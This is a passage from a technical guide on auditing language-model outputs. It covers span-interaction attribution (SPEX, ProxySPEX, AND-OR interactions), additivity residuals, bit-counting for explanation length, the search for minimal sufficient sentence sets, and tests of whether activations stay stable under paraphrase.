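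Fourier coefficients or Banzhaf indices are the natural choice for an audit that reports R² on independently drawn masks. Shapley weighting correlates the presence of one span with the presence of others, and Ma and colleagues explain that the variance then no longer splits into separate shares for single spans, pairs and so on.

### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a set of three spans has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it probably do too.

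They measured this on 20 examples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. They used accurate SPEX surrogates (R² above 0.9) and took the largest coefficients, each of which belongs to a set of spans. They removed one span at a time from each set and counted how often the smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest. The rate was above 80% however many coefficients they included.

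We can expect this because, when k spans work only together or when any one of them is enough, all their subsets have equally large coefficients at p = 1/2. Double negation is an exception because the pair has a large coefficient but neither word does on its own.

ProxySPEX runs the model on uniform random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. A decision tree sorts the masks by whether one span is present, then by whether another is, and so on. Boosting adds up many such trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A tree has to split on one span before it can find that span's interaction with another, so trees learn hierarchical interactions easily. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest.

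On reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, or about 1,300 to 5,200 runs for 98 sentences. Total time fell only by a factor of three to five, partly because fitting the trees also takes time. The trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random five-way interactions with no smaller terms. A low held-out R² would reveal such a failure, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was missing hierarchy or too few masks.

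The fitted surrogate also helps find spans to remove together. Butler and colleagues find the set whose removal most changes the predicted score by solving an integer program, which needs no further runs of the model. In the bridge example, a surrogate with a term for the two sentences that repeat the year would identify the pair that JoPA's swaps can miss. The tester should still remove the set and run the model, because the search tends to pick sets whose effect the surrogate overestimates.

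### The residual left at each order

Ma and colleagues use the decomposition to define a measure they call the additivity residual. The residual at order r is the share of the variance that the best model does not explain when each of its terms involves at most r parts. The first-order residual is 1 minus the R² of the best additive model. The second-order residual is the share still unexplained after adding a term for every pair, and the difference between the two residuals is the share due to pairs.

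Ma and colleagues removed features of a sparse autoencoder instead of pieces of text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed each one at random with probability 1/2, and recorded a score such as the difference between two candidate words. For each prompt, they used 256 of these random masks to fit a model of the score and 128 to test it.

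Across three models and six simple behaviours, the median first-order residual was between 0.015 and 0.082, so additive models explained more than 90% of the variance. Adding features to steer Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, gave a much larger residual, which was 0.64 with single features and still 0.39 with all pairs.

The mathematics applies unchanged to input spans, because it holds for any score and any independent masks. A guarantee about rankings also carries over. If we weight each pair of masks by the squared difference between their scores, the pairs that the best model of order r ranks in the wrong order carry at most a fraction of the total weight equal to the model's residual. With a residual of 0.05, that is at most 5% of the weight, so serious ranking errors are rare.

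Their results also help in choosing the number of masks. A model with 16 parts and all their pairs has 137 coefficients. Adding the pairs improved the ranking of new masks in only 9 of the 18 settings with 160 fitting masks, but in all 18 with 224. The estimated second-order residual was still falling at 256 masks, so finding its exact value requires more masks. Two masks per coefficient seems a reasonable minimum for a fit without a penalty, which means about 900 masks for 30 spans and 9,700 for 98.

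The small residuals probably don't carry over to deleting sentences. Removing a feature late in the network leaves only a few layers in which effects can combine, while deleting a sentence changes the computation from the start. Ma and colleagues found that residuals also shrank with depth inside the network. For a name-copying task in Mistral-7B, the first-order residual was 0.18 at layer 8 and 0.02 at layer 24. Random recombinations of the features usually showed the same trend, so it can't be due only to how the autoencoders divide the activations.

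These recombinations also gave larger residuals than the original features in all 18 settings, even though they described the same activations. For Mistral-7B's choice of verb form, the median residual rose from 0.02 to 0.12. With text, the equivalent of choosing features is choosing where to divide the input into spans. An output may appear to depend on many interactions when the spans are words but be nearly additive when they are sentences.

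### Pairs, merged units or no additive account

The following rule is a convention, and its thresholds should depend on how much error is acceptable in an audit. The rule is based on the surrogate's typical error, which is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the scores. The error is about a third of the standard deviation at an R² of 0.9, and half at 0.75. If the scores come from sampled answers, R² here means the raw R² divided by the noise ceiling.

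1. **Check the scale and the keep rate.** If the score is a probability, refit on log-odds. Fit and test the additive model at p = 0.5 and again at p = 0.9. Keep it if R² is at least 0.9 at both rates.
2. **Add pairwise terms if it is not.** Up to about 30 spans, fit every pair. For longer texts, use ProxySPEX or limit the pairs to the spans with the largest weights, plus any that repeat the same facts. Keep the pairs if R² on new masks reaches 0.9.
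3. **Merge spans that interact mainly with each other.** This suits a repeated fact or a sentence that makes sense only after the one before it. Draw new masks that keep or remove each merged unit as a whole, and test again.
4. **Give up the additive account** if the best pairwise or merged model stays below 0.75 at either keep rate. Between 0.75 and 0.9, report the weights and interactions as approximate, with the typical error beside them.

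In the bridge example, merging sentences 4 and 9 raises the additive R² at p = 0.5 from 0.67 to 1. However, the merged model can no longer predict the effect of deleting only one of the two sentences, so the pairwise term is the better choice if that is the planned edit. Merging can also make any text look additive, since a single unit containing every sentence always has an R² of 1. The tester therefore has to report the number and length of the remaining units. If sentence 1 interacts with 2, 2 with 3 and so on through the document, merging would combine the whole text into one unit, and it is better to stop.

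By this rule, the shortest HotpotQA questions would fail with pairs alone, at 0.63 on average. SPEX reached 0.87 on them, so the output was still fairly predictable, but only from terms that combine several sentences. In such a case the auditor shouldn't publish a list of sentences with weights. The drop from removing a particular set of spans and the score from keeping only that set are still valid measurements, because neither assumes that effects add up.

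## Testing whether a short explanation is enough

An explanation of a model's output must be much shorter than what it replaces, as well as accurate. A printout of every arithmetic operation that produced the output would reproduce every probability exactly. But for an 8-billion-parameter model, it would list roughly 16 billion operations per token, and nobody could learn from it which sentences mattered. A table with the score for every mask would also pass any test of accuracy, but it has the same fault.

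Accuracy can also fail to decide between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two accounts of the same network that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit to it raises

log P(data | E) − k(E)

The first term is accuracy, the log-probability of the observed data if E is true. The second is complexity, which they suggest measuring by the number of things E posits, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. They also want an explanation to be fruitful, meaning that it predicts data that weren't available when it was written. For an additive model of a prompt, these new data are the scores of held-out masks.

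### Plotting error against size

1. On the fitting masks, choose the best explanation with one term, then with two, three and so on, and refit the weights each time.
2. Predict the scores of the test masks, and plot the share of variance left unexplained (1 − R²) against the number of terms.
3. At each size, draw many random explanations with the same number and kind of terms, refit their weights, and plot their average error and its spread.
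4. Report the smallest explanation whose error is within the tolerance set beforehand, and how far it beats the random ones.

In the Antarctic example, the three largest weights were 58.1, 33.9 and 3.06. If the score were exactly the sum of those three contributions, each sentence's share of the variance would be proportional to its squared weight. The best one-sentence explanation would leave 26% of the variance unexplained, and the best two-sentence explanation would leave 0.2%. Two random sentences would leave 98% on average, because k random spans out of n explain an average of k/n of the variance of any additive score. In the average function, where all nine spans contribute equally, the best explanation of each size does no better than a random one.

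### Counting bits

Counting terms treats a joint effect of nine spans as no more complex than the effect of one. Bits are a fairer measure. There are 152,096 ways to choose 3 sentences out of 98, so naming the three takes log₂ 152,096 ≈ 17.2 bits. Naming an arbitrary subset takes 98 bits, one yes or no per sentence. (If the reader doesn't know in advance that there are three sentences, stating the number adds up to 7 bits.)

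Weights and interaction terms take additional bits. The table uses 8 bits per weight, enough to distinguish 256 values, and includes an intercept in each explanation.

| Explanation | Bits for names | Bits for weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 sentences | 17.2 | 32 | 49 |
| 3 sentences and one interaction between two of them | 18.8 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 sentences and one interaction between any two of the 98 | 29.4 | 40 | 69 |
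| All 98 sentences | 0 | 792 | 792 |

Bits also help decide whether a longer explanation is worth having. Suppose a tester has to send a colleague the scores of T masks, and does so by sending the explanation followed by corrections for its errors. If the errors are roughly normal, reducing their variance from v₀ to v₁ shortens the corrections by

(T/2) × log₂(v₀/v₁) bits

Adding a fourth sentence to the explanation adds 12.6 bits to its length, 4.6 for the sentence's name and 8 for its weight. With 200 masks, the addition is justified if it cuts the error variance by about 8%. With 2,000 masks, a cut of 0.9% is enough. This is the trade-off in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formula, with complexity measured in bits. More masks justify a longer explanation without making it easier to read, so an auditor also needs a limit on length that suits the reader.

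### Sets of sentences that are enough alone

Sometimes an auditor only needs to find a few sentences that produce the same answer when kept alone, not to predict the score of every mask. The share kept, defined earlier, measures how well a given set of sentences preserves the answer. The whole input always preserves it, so saying that a set is enough is informative only if the set is small. Finding the smallest set that works is harder than measuring a given one.

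Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three meanings of "enough":

- **Baseline:** the answer stays the same when one fixed replacement, such as a placeholder, takes the place of everything else.
- **Probabilistic:** the answer stays the same with at least a stated probability when the rest of the input varies at random.
- **Robust:** the answer stays the same whatever the rest of the input contains, within a stated range.

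Checking whether one set is sufficient in the baseline sense takes a single run. For a probabilistic check, the tester can keep the set and draw 100 random masks for the other sentences. If the answer stays the same in all 100 runs, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Establishing robust sufficiency over an unlimited range of texts requires a proof about the network, because no number of runs can cover them all.

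Bassan and colleagues warn that searching for the smallest set can make the problem of unusual inputs worse. The search tries many odd fragments and may return one that gives the right answer by accident. The probabilistic check offers some protection because it puts other sentences back.

The usual method is a greedy backward search:

1. Start with every sentence.
2. Remove one sentence and run the model.
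3. If the answer changes, put the sentence back permanently. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Continue until every sentence has had one turn.

Trying to remove each sentence in turn takes only 98 runs for 98 sentences, but the result may not be the smallest set. Suppose sentence 4 of a ten-sentence document says that a bridge opened in 1947. Sentence 7 says it opened five years after the station, and sentence 8 says the station opened in 1942. Sentence 4 alone is enough to give the year, and so are sentences 7 and 8 together. Neither set would be enough with a sentence removed, but the first is smaller. A search from sentence 1 to sentence 10 removes sentence 4, because sentences 7 and 8 still give the year, and ends with those two. A search in the opposite direction ends with only sentence 4.

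Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the result of greedy search can depend strongly on the order of deletion. As with repeated facts, ranking the sentences by their effect when added to the empty text works better here than ranking them by their leave-one-out effects, because the search then tries to remove sentence 4 last. Trying several orders and keeping the shortest result also takes little compute.

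When greedy search tests for robust sufficiency, no smaller part of the set it finds is enough by itself. Testing by simple deletion gives a weaker guarantee. For example, the search keeps both negating words in a double negation because removing only one would change the answer, even though removing both would not.

### When finding the smallest set is feasible

Trying every set of up to five sentences out of 98 would take about 72 million runs. Bassan and colleagues prove that no shortcut is likely to work in every case for classifiers built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

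| Meaning of "enough" | Finding the smallest set | Getting within a factor of the smallest size |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | NP-hard for a factor of n^(1−ε) |
| Probabilistic | NP^PP-hard | NP-hard for a factor of n^(1−ε) |
| Robust | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard for a factor of n^(1/2−ε) |

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and computer scientists believe that the classes NP^PP and Σ₂ᴾ contain still harder problems. The whole input is at most n times as large as the smallest non-empty set, so the baseline result means that an efficient method probably can't guarantee much better than returning the whole input.

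These results describe the worst case. If one sentence determines the answer, a tester can find it in 98 runs by trying each sentence alone. The theorems also don't cover transformers, although their design gives no reason to expect an easier search.

An additive structure makes the problem much easier. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pass each input feature through its own small network and add up the results. The method first bounds how far each feature could push the score towards the opposite answer, and sorts the features by that bound. It then uses binary search to find how many of the top features it must hold fixed. This works because replacing a feature in a sufficient set with a more influential one leaves the set sufficient. The number of checks in the binary search grows with the logarithm of the number of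 features, so 98 features need about seven.

Refaeli and colleagues consider models in which features do interact. Each model is a sum of components, and each component depends on a group of features. They prove that finding the smallest robust set is Σ₂ᴾ-hard even when the groups have a fixed maximum size. The search becomes manageable if the groups overlap little, or if the auditor accepts a stricter meaning of "enough" in which components that share a feature can each be given a different value for it.

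They illustrate the stricter meaning with two components that share a feature. When the feature is 0, the components contribute −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The sum is always 1, so the feature can safely vary. If each component takes its own worst value, the sum is −4, so the stricter test rejects a set that is actually sufficient. The sets it accepts are always valid but can be larger than necessary. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the accepted sets were still significantly smaller than those from standard greedy methods.

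Both papers cover models built to be additive or nearly additive, which excludes language models. An auditor can still apply the idea to a surrogate that accurately predicts the language model's output on held-out masks. If the surrogate is additive, the smallest set that reaches a target score consists of the spans with the largest positive weights. For the concentrated effects used earlier (6, 2, 0.5, 0.5 and six smaller ones), the top two spans keep 80% of the total and the top four keep 90%. The auditor can then run the language model once on the chosen set to check whether it reaches the target score.

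### Descriptions made of AND and OR

An explanation can also combine spans by simple logic. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, describe a network's output as a sum of AND interactions, each of which adds its effect only when all the spans in a set S are present. They measure the effect by the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

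w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) f(S′)

The sum runs over every subset S′ of S, and f(S′) is the score when only the spans in S′ are kept. For two spans, the dividend is the interaction I₁₂ measured with all other spans removed. The empty set's dividend is the score of the empty text. To predict the score of any mask, the tester adds the dividends of every set whose spans are all present.

The predictions are exact for all 2ⁿ masks for any function, even a table of random numbers, because there are as many dividends as scores. Ren and colleagues report an error of about 10⁻¹¹ for a network trained on census data, compared with 55.6 for Shapley values, but their method uses 2ⁿ numbers and Shapley values use only n. More informatively, they found that most dividends were close to zero, and that 10 to 100 interactions were usually enough to approximate the outputs of the networks they tested.

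Later work adds OR interactions, which suit repeated facts because they take effect when at least one span in the set is present. If two sentences repeat a fact worth 4 nats, describing their effect takes three AND terms (4, 4 and −4) but only one OR term (4). With three copies, it takes seven AND terms. AND terms are also inefficient for parity, which over nine spans takes 511 of them but only one term in the Fourier expansion.

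In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply AND-OR interactions to multiple-choice questions, treating each word of the question and its options as a span. They report that the top 3% or 5% of interactions match the model's outputs on all masked inputs with very little error.

The number of terms is the figure to report, rather than the percentage of interactions, because the same percentage describes a much longer explanation as the text grows. Qin and colleagues count an AND and an OR interaction for each subset of the words. Ten words have 1,024 subsets and therefore 2,048 interactions, so the top 3% is about 61 terms, while an additive model has 11 parameters. One of their examples has 13 words and 16,384 interactions, so the top 3% is about 490 terms, while an additive model has 14 parameters.

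### The case for sparsity

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) give better evidence for sparsity than that percentage. They extracted AND-OR interactions from language models, image classifiers and a classifier of 3D shapes, using ten words or phrases for each prompt. The average number of interactions with a noticeable effect ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the model, and was fairly stable across model sizes. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masks with an R² of 0.997.

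They also offer a reason to expect this. If the average score over all masks that keep exactly k spans rises steadily and smoothly as k increases, they can bound the number of interactions with large effects. The bound is loose when positive and negative effects mostly cancel, and they measured the cancellation instead of deriving it. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) summarizes an earlier proof, which also assumed that the network has no interactions above a certain order. Parity violates the new conditions on the average score, because its average alternates between 0 and 1 as k increases. A tester can check these conditions for a particular prompt with a few random masks at each k. The conditions may fail when a document contains evidence against the answer.

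Similar interactions also appear in different models. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) typically extracted 50 to 150 interactions per prompt in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. The interactions that two language models shared tended to involve fewer words and accounted for most of the score. Those found in only one model largely cancelled each other out.

An R² of 0.997 is hard to dismiss as an artefact. If the 1,024 scores were random numbers, the 100 largest Fourier terms would explain only a little over 40% of their variance. This comparison is imperfect because AND-OR extraction has twice as many terms to choose from. Qin and colleagues also divide the score between its AND and OR parts to make the interactions as sparse as possible, and Ren and colleagues tune the replacement for missing inputs for the same purpose. A good control would be to shuffle the scores among the masks, repeat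 the whole extraction, and count the terms it needs.

Zhang and colleagues measured R² on the same masks they used to compute the interactions. Their result therefore shows that a short description can summarize scores already measured, but not that it can predict scores for masks nobody has run. SPEX and ProxySPEX passed that harder test on some tasks, using terms from the Fourier expansion.

Whether the 61-term AND-OR model is better than the 11-parameter additive model depends on how well the additive model fits. Naming 61 of 2,048 interactions and giving their weights takes about 890 bits, compared with 88 for the additive model and 8,192 for the full table of 1,024 scores. Suppose the additive model leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and the AND-OR model leaves 1%. The AND-OR model then needs about 2,400 fewer bits to correct its predictions for the 1,024 masks, which is more than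 the extra 800 bits needed to describe it. If the additive model left only 2% unexplained, the difference in corrections would be about 500 bits, and the additive model would be better. Even in the first case, an auditor might prefer the additive model for a reader who can't follow 61 terms.

### The next prompt

Each of these measurements describes a single input. Ren and colleagues point out that different inputs mainly trigger different interactions, so short explanations of two outputs may have little in common. Zhang and colleagues found some overlap within narrow categories of images. For a classifier that detects glasses, a list of 100 common interactions between parts of the face covered 83.0% of the noticeable interactions in an average photograph. Faces have the same parts in every photograph, but a given sentence in one document has no counterpart in another.

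A short explanation may change when only the prompt's formatting does. Qin and colleagues kept the question and options fixed and altered only the template, for example by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the noticeable interactions were unstable (their effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half) even when the model gave the same answer. Some of this instability may come from the extraction method, since small differences in the scores could change how interactions are divided between AND and OR.

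Interactions among many words were the least stable. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing the template moved the effect of "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong. An auditor reusing an explanation should keep its terms, refit only the weights on the new prompt, and compare the refitted explanation's held-out error with that of random explanations of the same size.

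## Testing whether representations survive paraphrase

To test whether the model used a span's wording or its meaning, the tester rewrites the span to state the same fact in different words, leaves the rest of the input unchanged, and runs the model again. Deleting the span doesn't show which one the model used.

To measure how paraphrasing affects the output, the tester needs only the score already used for deletions. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers the log-probability of the answer by 4 nats. If ten paraphrases of the sentence change the log-probability by 0.2 nats on average, nearly all of the effect comes from the fact the sentence states. If they change it by 3 nats, much of the effect depends on the phrasing. The trolley puzzle was an extreme case of dependence on phrasing, since replacing four words with synonyms almost eliminated the model's error.

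Whether the internal representation also stays the same is a separate matter, and checking it requires access to the activations.

### Stable answers and stable activations

An answer can stay the same while the activations change, because later layers may not use the part that changed. Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the later layers use only the first. Rewording the input could then change the activation from (3, 0) to (3, 5) without affecting the output.

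A model can give different answers to two paraphrases even when a test finds that their representations match. In practice, testers compare the activations at a single position, or one quantity read from them, and the difference that affects the answer may be somewhere else. If the activations at one layer were exactly the same at every position, the answers would be the same too, because those activations determine everything the later layers do.

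Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found both cases in one small experiment. Venkatesh listed the word "apple" ten times and asked Llama-3.2-3B for the count, using five wordings. Venkatesh then read the activations with the logit lens, which uses the model's final step to turn an earlier layer's activations into token probabilities. The table shows the number the lens ranked highest before and after layer 26, close to the end of the network.

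| Wording | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The activations entering layer 26 decode to 10 under both the original and "how many" wordings, but the answer is 14 under the original and 10 under "how many". Under "tally", the answer is also 10, but the activations decode to 8.

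Two activations that decode to the same number can still differ in many other ways, so the experiment doesn't show identical states leading to different answers. One part of layer 26 pushed towards the wrong answer under both wordings, but more strongly under the original (1.75 units of log-odds) than under "how many" (1.06). The experiment shows that a tester can't infer a stable answer from a stable readout, but it used only one model and one list, so it provides little evidence about how often that inference fails.

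### Writing the paraphrases and their controls

The full test has five steps.

1. Write at least ten paraphrases of the span, varying both vocabulary and sentence structure.
2. Ask readers who haven't seen the model's outputs to check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning.
3. Write two sets of control edits: some that change the meaning while altering about as much text as the paraphrases do, and some that change only superficial features.
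4. Put each version in the same place in the input, run the model, and record the output score and the activations at layers and positions chosen in advance.
5. Compare the distances between versions with the same meaning to the distances between versions with different meanings.

Step 2 is harder than it sounds. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) used a language model to rewrite 239 political statements in ways that keep nearly all the vocabulary, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, and checked the results by hand. Only 194 statements had a valid version with the voice changed, and only 122 had one that replaced a verb with a phrase like "make a request".

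One original says that event organizers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. A rewrite begins "It is the vaccination certificate that organizers of events should be able to request". Many readers would take this to imply a contrast with other documents, so a small change in agreement might be reasonable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites may still change the meaning slightly.

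Four models from Google and Alibaba, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, rated their agreement with each version on a seven-point scale. Rewording typically shifted the ratings by 0.3 points (for verb phrases in Qwen3-14B) to 1.2 points (for "It is ... that" sentences in Gemma-3-4B). Sampling noise alone would have shifted Gemma's ratings by less than half a point. Outputs can therefore depend on sentence structure even when almost every content word stays the same.

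A practical check is to list the questions a reader could answer from the original span and see whether they would get the same answers from the paraphrase. The paraphrase shouldn't let them answer additional questions either.

The controls in step 3 deal with differences in the amount of text altered. A paraphrase often replaces most of the words in a sentence, while adding "not" reverses the meaning with one. A representation that tracked only the words would then move further under the paraphrase. If the meaning-changing edits instead come from an unrelated topic, they replace all the vocabulary, and the same representation would seem to track meaning. For "The bridge opened in 1947", a better set of edits would be:

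| Type of edit | Small edit | Larger edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The bridge opened during 1947. | It was in 1947 that the bridge opened. |
| Change of meaning | The bridge closed in 1947. | It was in 1947 that the bridge closed. |
| Superficial edit | the bridge opened in 1947. | THE BRIDGE OPENED IN 1947. |

The superficial edits show how far an activation moves when the text changes only in ways a reader wouldn't care about. It is better to match edits by tokens than by words, because a model may split one word into several tokens and leave another whole.

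Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, built pairs of prompts with equal token counts. One prompt reads "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?", with Alice and Bob as the options. Changing "left of" to "right of" reverses the answer, but renaming Alice and Bob to Clara and David throughout doesn't. In both models tested, reversing the relation moved a late-layer measure more than renaming did, although renaming replaces more words. However, the measure treats the correct and incorrect options differently, so part of the change comes from swapping those labels. The samples were also small, with 30 valid pairs for one model and 20 for the other.

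Paraphrases can also serve as controls for other edits. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited a rule that models had stated in their own reasoning. Neutralizing the rule made the choices it favoured 10 to 15 percentage points less common, while paraphrasing it had no such effect.

### Where to read and how to compare

Rewording usually changes the number of tokens, so most positions in the two versions don't correspond. The last token before the answer and the last token of the reworded span are easy to match. The activation at the first can draw on the whole input. The second is closer to the rewording, but in the usual left-to-right model its activation can't reflect anything that comes later. If the question follows the document, a difference at the end of the span can't depend on the question.

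Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, state the criterion for a passing representation in two parts. Let Φ(x) be the activation for input x at a chosen layer and position. If x₁ and x₂ are paraphrases and x₃ has a different meaning, then

Φ(x₁) ≈ Φ(x₂) and Φ(x₁) ≉ Φ(x₃)

They call this the within-between criterion. It sets no threshold for how close is close enough, and distances at different layers have different scales. To avoid both problems, the tester can pair every paraphrase with every meaning-changed version and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the paraphrase is closer to the original. If activations carry no information about meaning, and the edits are matched, the expected percentage is 50%.

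Suppose five paraphrases are at distances 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 from the original, and five matched edits that change the meaning are at 4.5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The paraphrase is closer in 24 of the 25 pairs, or 96%. With ten versions of each kind and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a result of 70% would be weak evidence that paraphrases tend to be closer.

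Many testers use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It misleads when all activations point in similar directions. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Two unrelated sentences, whose individual vectors are also at right angles to each other, have a cosine similarity of 100/101 = 0.990. Two paraphrases have a cosine similarity of 0.999 if their individual vectors have a similarity of 0.9. The score for paraphrases is therefore hard to interpret without the score for unrelated sentences.

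Eliasof cites several earlier studies in which activations lie in a narrow cone, and one in which a few unusually large dimensions dominate both cosine similarity and ordinary distance. Subtracting the average activation removes the shared vector, which changes the similarities in the example from 0.990 and 0.999 to 0 and 0.9. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation keeps a few dimensions from dominating. The tester should estimate the average and the standard deviations on a large set of other texts. If the average comes only from the two activations being compared, subtracting it leaves them pointing in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1 whatever the texts mean.

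### Evidence for and against invariance

Dasgupta and colleagues looked for a part of the activation that meets the criterion. They wrote 1,400 groups of sentences, each with an original, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with a different meaning. For the question "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?". Half of the versions with a different meaning stay on topic ("What is the national currency of France?") and half change the topic ("What is the longest river in South America?").

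For each direction v in activation space, they compute the ratio

λ(v) = (average squared movement along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared movement along v when only the wording changes)

They keep the directions with the largest ratios, and call the part of the activation along them the invariant component and the rest the nuisance component. They repeat the calculation for each group of sentences, using half of its versions to find the directions and the other half for testing.

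In nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, they then replaced the original sentence's invariant component with another sentence's and let the model continue. They measured the change in the predicted next token by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.034 to 0.052 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.337 to 0.427 when it came from a version in the same group with a changed meaning, and 0.974 to 0.986 when it came from another group. In every model, a change of meaning within the group had 8 to 10 times the effect of a paraphrase.

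This is good evidence that part of the representation depends more on meaning than on wording. However, paraphrases have a small effect partly because the method picks directions in which they barely differ, and replacing a vector with a similar one changes little. A KL divergence of 0.04 can also matter in practice. For a model evenly split between two answers, it would correspond to the probability of one answer rising from 50% to 64% (assuming natural logarithms).

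Swapping the nuisance component between paraphrases also changed the output noticeably in the one model for which Dasgupta and colleagues plot the result, and the effect didn't differ consistently between paraphrases and changes of meaning. The activation as a whole therefore didn't meet the criterion. The directions are specific to each group, so an auditor would have to find them again for each input. The sentences are also synthetic and short, and Dasgupta and colleagues say that the method is untested on long inputs.

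Eliasof's results with natural-language edits are less favourable. Eliasof measures how strongly the last-layer activations of different answer options vary together, relative to the activations within each option. Edits that changed the meaning affected this measure more than superficial control edits did. But rewrites that kept the meaning also affected it strongly, sometimes more than the changes of meaning did. Eliasof shows this in a figure without giving numbers, and concludes that the edits mix content with surface form too much to isolate the effect of meaning.

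The two results are compatible. Dasgupta and colleagues chose directions that were stable under paraphrase, while Eliasof's measure summarizes the activations without selecting for stability. A late layer can contain a stable component and still change a lot overall when the wording changes. A tester who compares whole activations should therefore expect some paraphrases to fail the test, even if the model represents their meaning correctly.

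Eliasof also gives an example of a measure that meets only half of the criterion. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns among the activations of a prompt's tokens, and it falls and then rises from the first layer to the last. When Eliasof made the instructions more concise, the curve across layers correlated with the original at 0.999. When Eliasof replaced the correct answer option with a plausible wrong one, the correlation was still 0.997. A tester who tried only the rewording would report almost perfect invariance and miss that the measure barely responds to meaning.

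Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested paraphrases by prediction instead of distance. They gave Llama-3-8B short stories with a question about the topic (prompt A) or the question "What emotion does this text express?" (prompt B). They then wrote three paraphrases of prompt B and, for each one, fitted a map f from the activations under prompt A to those under the paraphrase. Finally, they tested whether the map predicted the activations under the original wording of prompt B, on stories not used for fitting:

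R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

X_A and X_B hold the activations for all the test stories under the two prompts. A map that does no better than leaving X_A unchanged scores 0. The simplest map added one fixed vector to every activation, and the most complex was a small neural network.

For Llama-3-8B, the maps fitted on paraphrases predicted the original prompt's activations almost as well as maps fitted on the original prompt, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision, which answered questions about the style of images, the paraphrase maps did almost as well only in the deeper layers. These results fit the idea that early layers depend more on wording, but the test covered only one question per model.

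The score is lenient because it compares the errors with the full distance between two different questions. If switching from topic to emotion moves the activations a long way, the map can miss moderate differences between paraphrases and still score well. The test also lacks a control in which the meaning changes. Fitting a map on a third question, such as one about writing style, and scoring it against the emotion prompt would show how much of the score any new question would get. An audit would also need to adapt the method, because Cheng and Kriegeskorte reworded the instruction and not the evidence in the text.

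### Swapping activations between wordings

The distance between two activations can't show whether the model uses the part that changed. Activation patching tests this directly by swapping activations.

1. Run the model on the paraphrase and save its activation at one layer and position.
2. Run the model on the original text, but put the saved activation in place of its own at that layer and position.
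3. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the output with that of the unmodified run.
4. Repeat with an activation from a matched change of meaning, and with a random change of the same size.

If an activation represents a fact independently of its wording, replacing it with the activation from a paraphrase should leave the output unchanged, while replacing it with the activation from text in which the fact is changed should alter the output. A random change of the same size shows how much any disturbance that large disrupts the output.

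The test is uninformative in the first and last layers. In the first layers, the last token's activation contains little information about the rest of the text, so swapping it has no effect, regardless of the source text. Swapping in the activation from the meaning-changed text reveals this problem, because that has no effect either. In the last layer, the activation at the same position completely determines the next token, so a swap copies the other run's output and repeats the output test with more computation.

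Swaps well before the last layer can have nearly the same problem. Cheng and Kriegeskorte asked LLaVA-OneVision "What is the capital of France?" alongside photographs, and it answered "Paris". When they replaced the last token's activation at layer 22 of 28 with one from the question "How many people are in this image?", the model gave a number instead.

Huang and colleagues ran the swap in the other direction, by putting activations from the original statement into the run on the reworded one. This suits cases where the rewording has changed the answer, because the swap might restore it. They measured restoration as the fraction of the change that the swap removed:

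R = 1 − d(swapped run, original) / d(reworded run, original)

Here d measures how far the probabilities on the seven-point scale have to move to match the original ones. R is 1 if the swap fully restores the original answer, 0 if it has no effect, and negative if it increases the difference.

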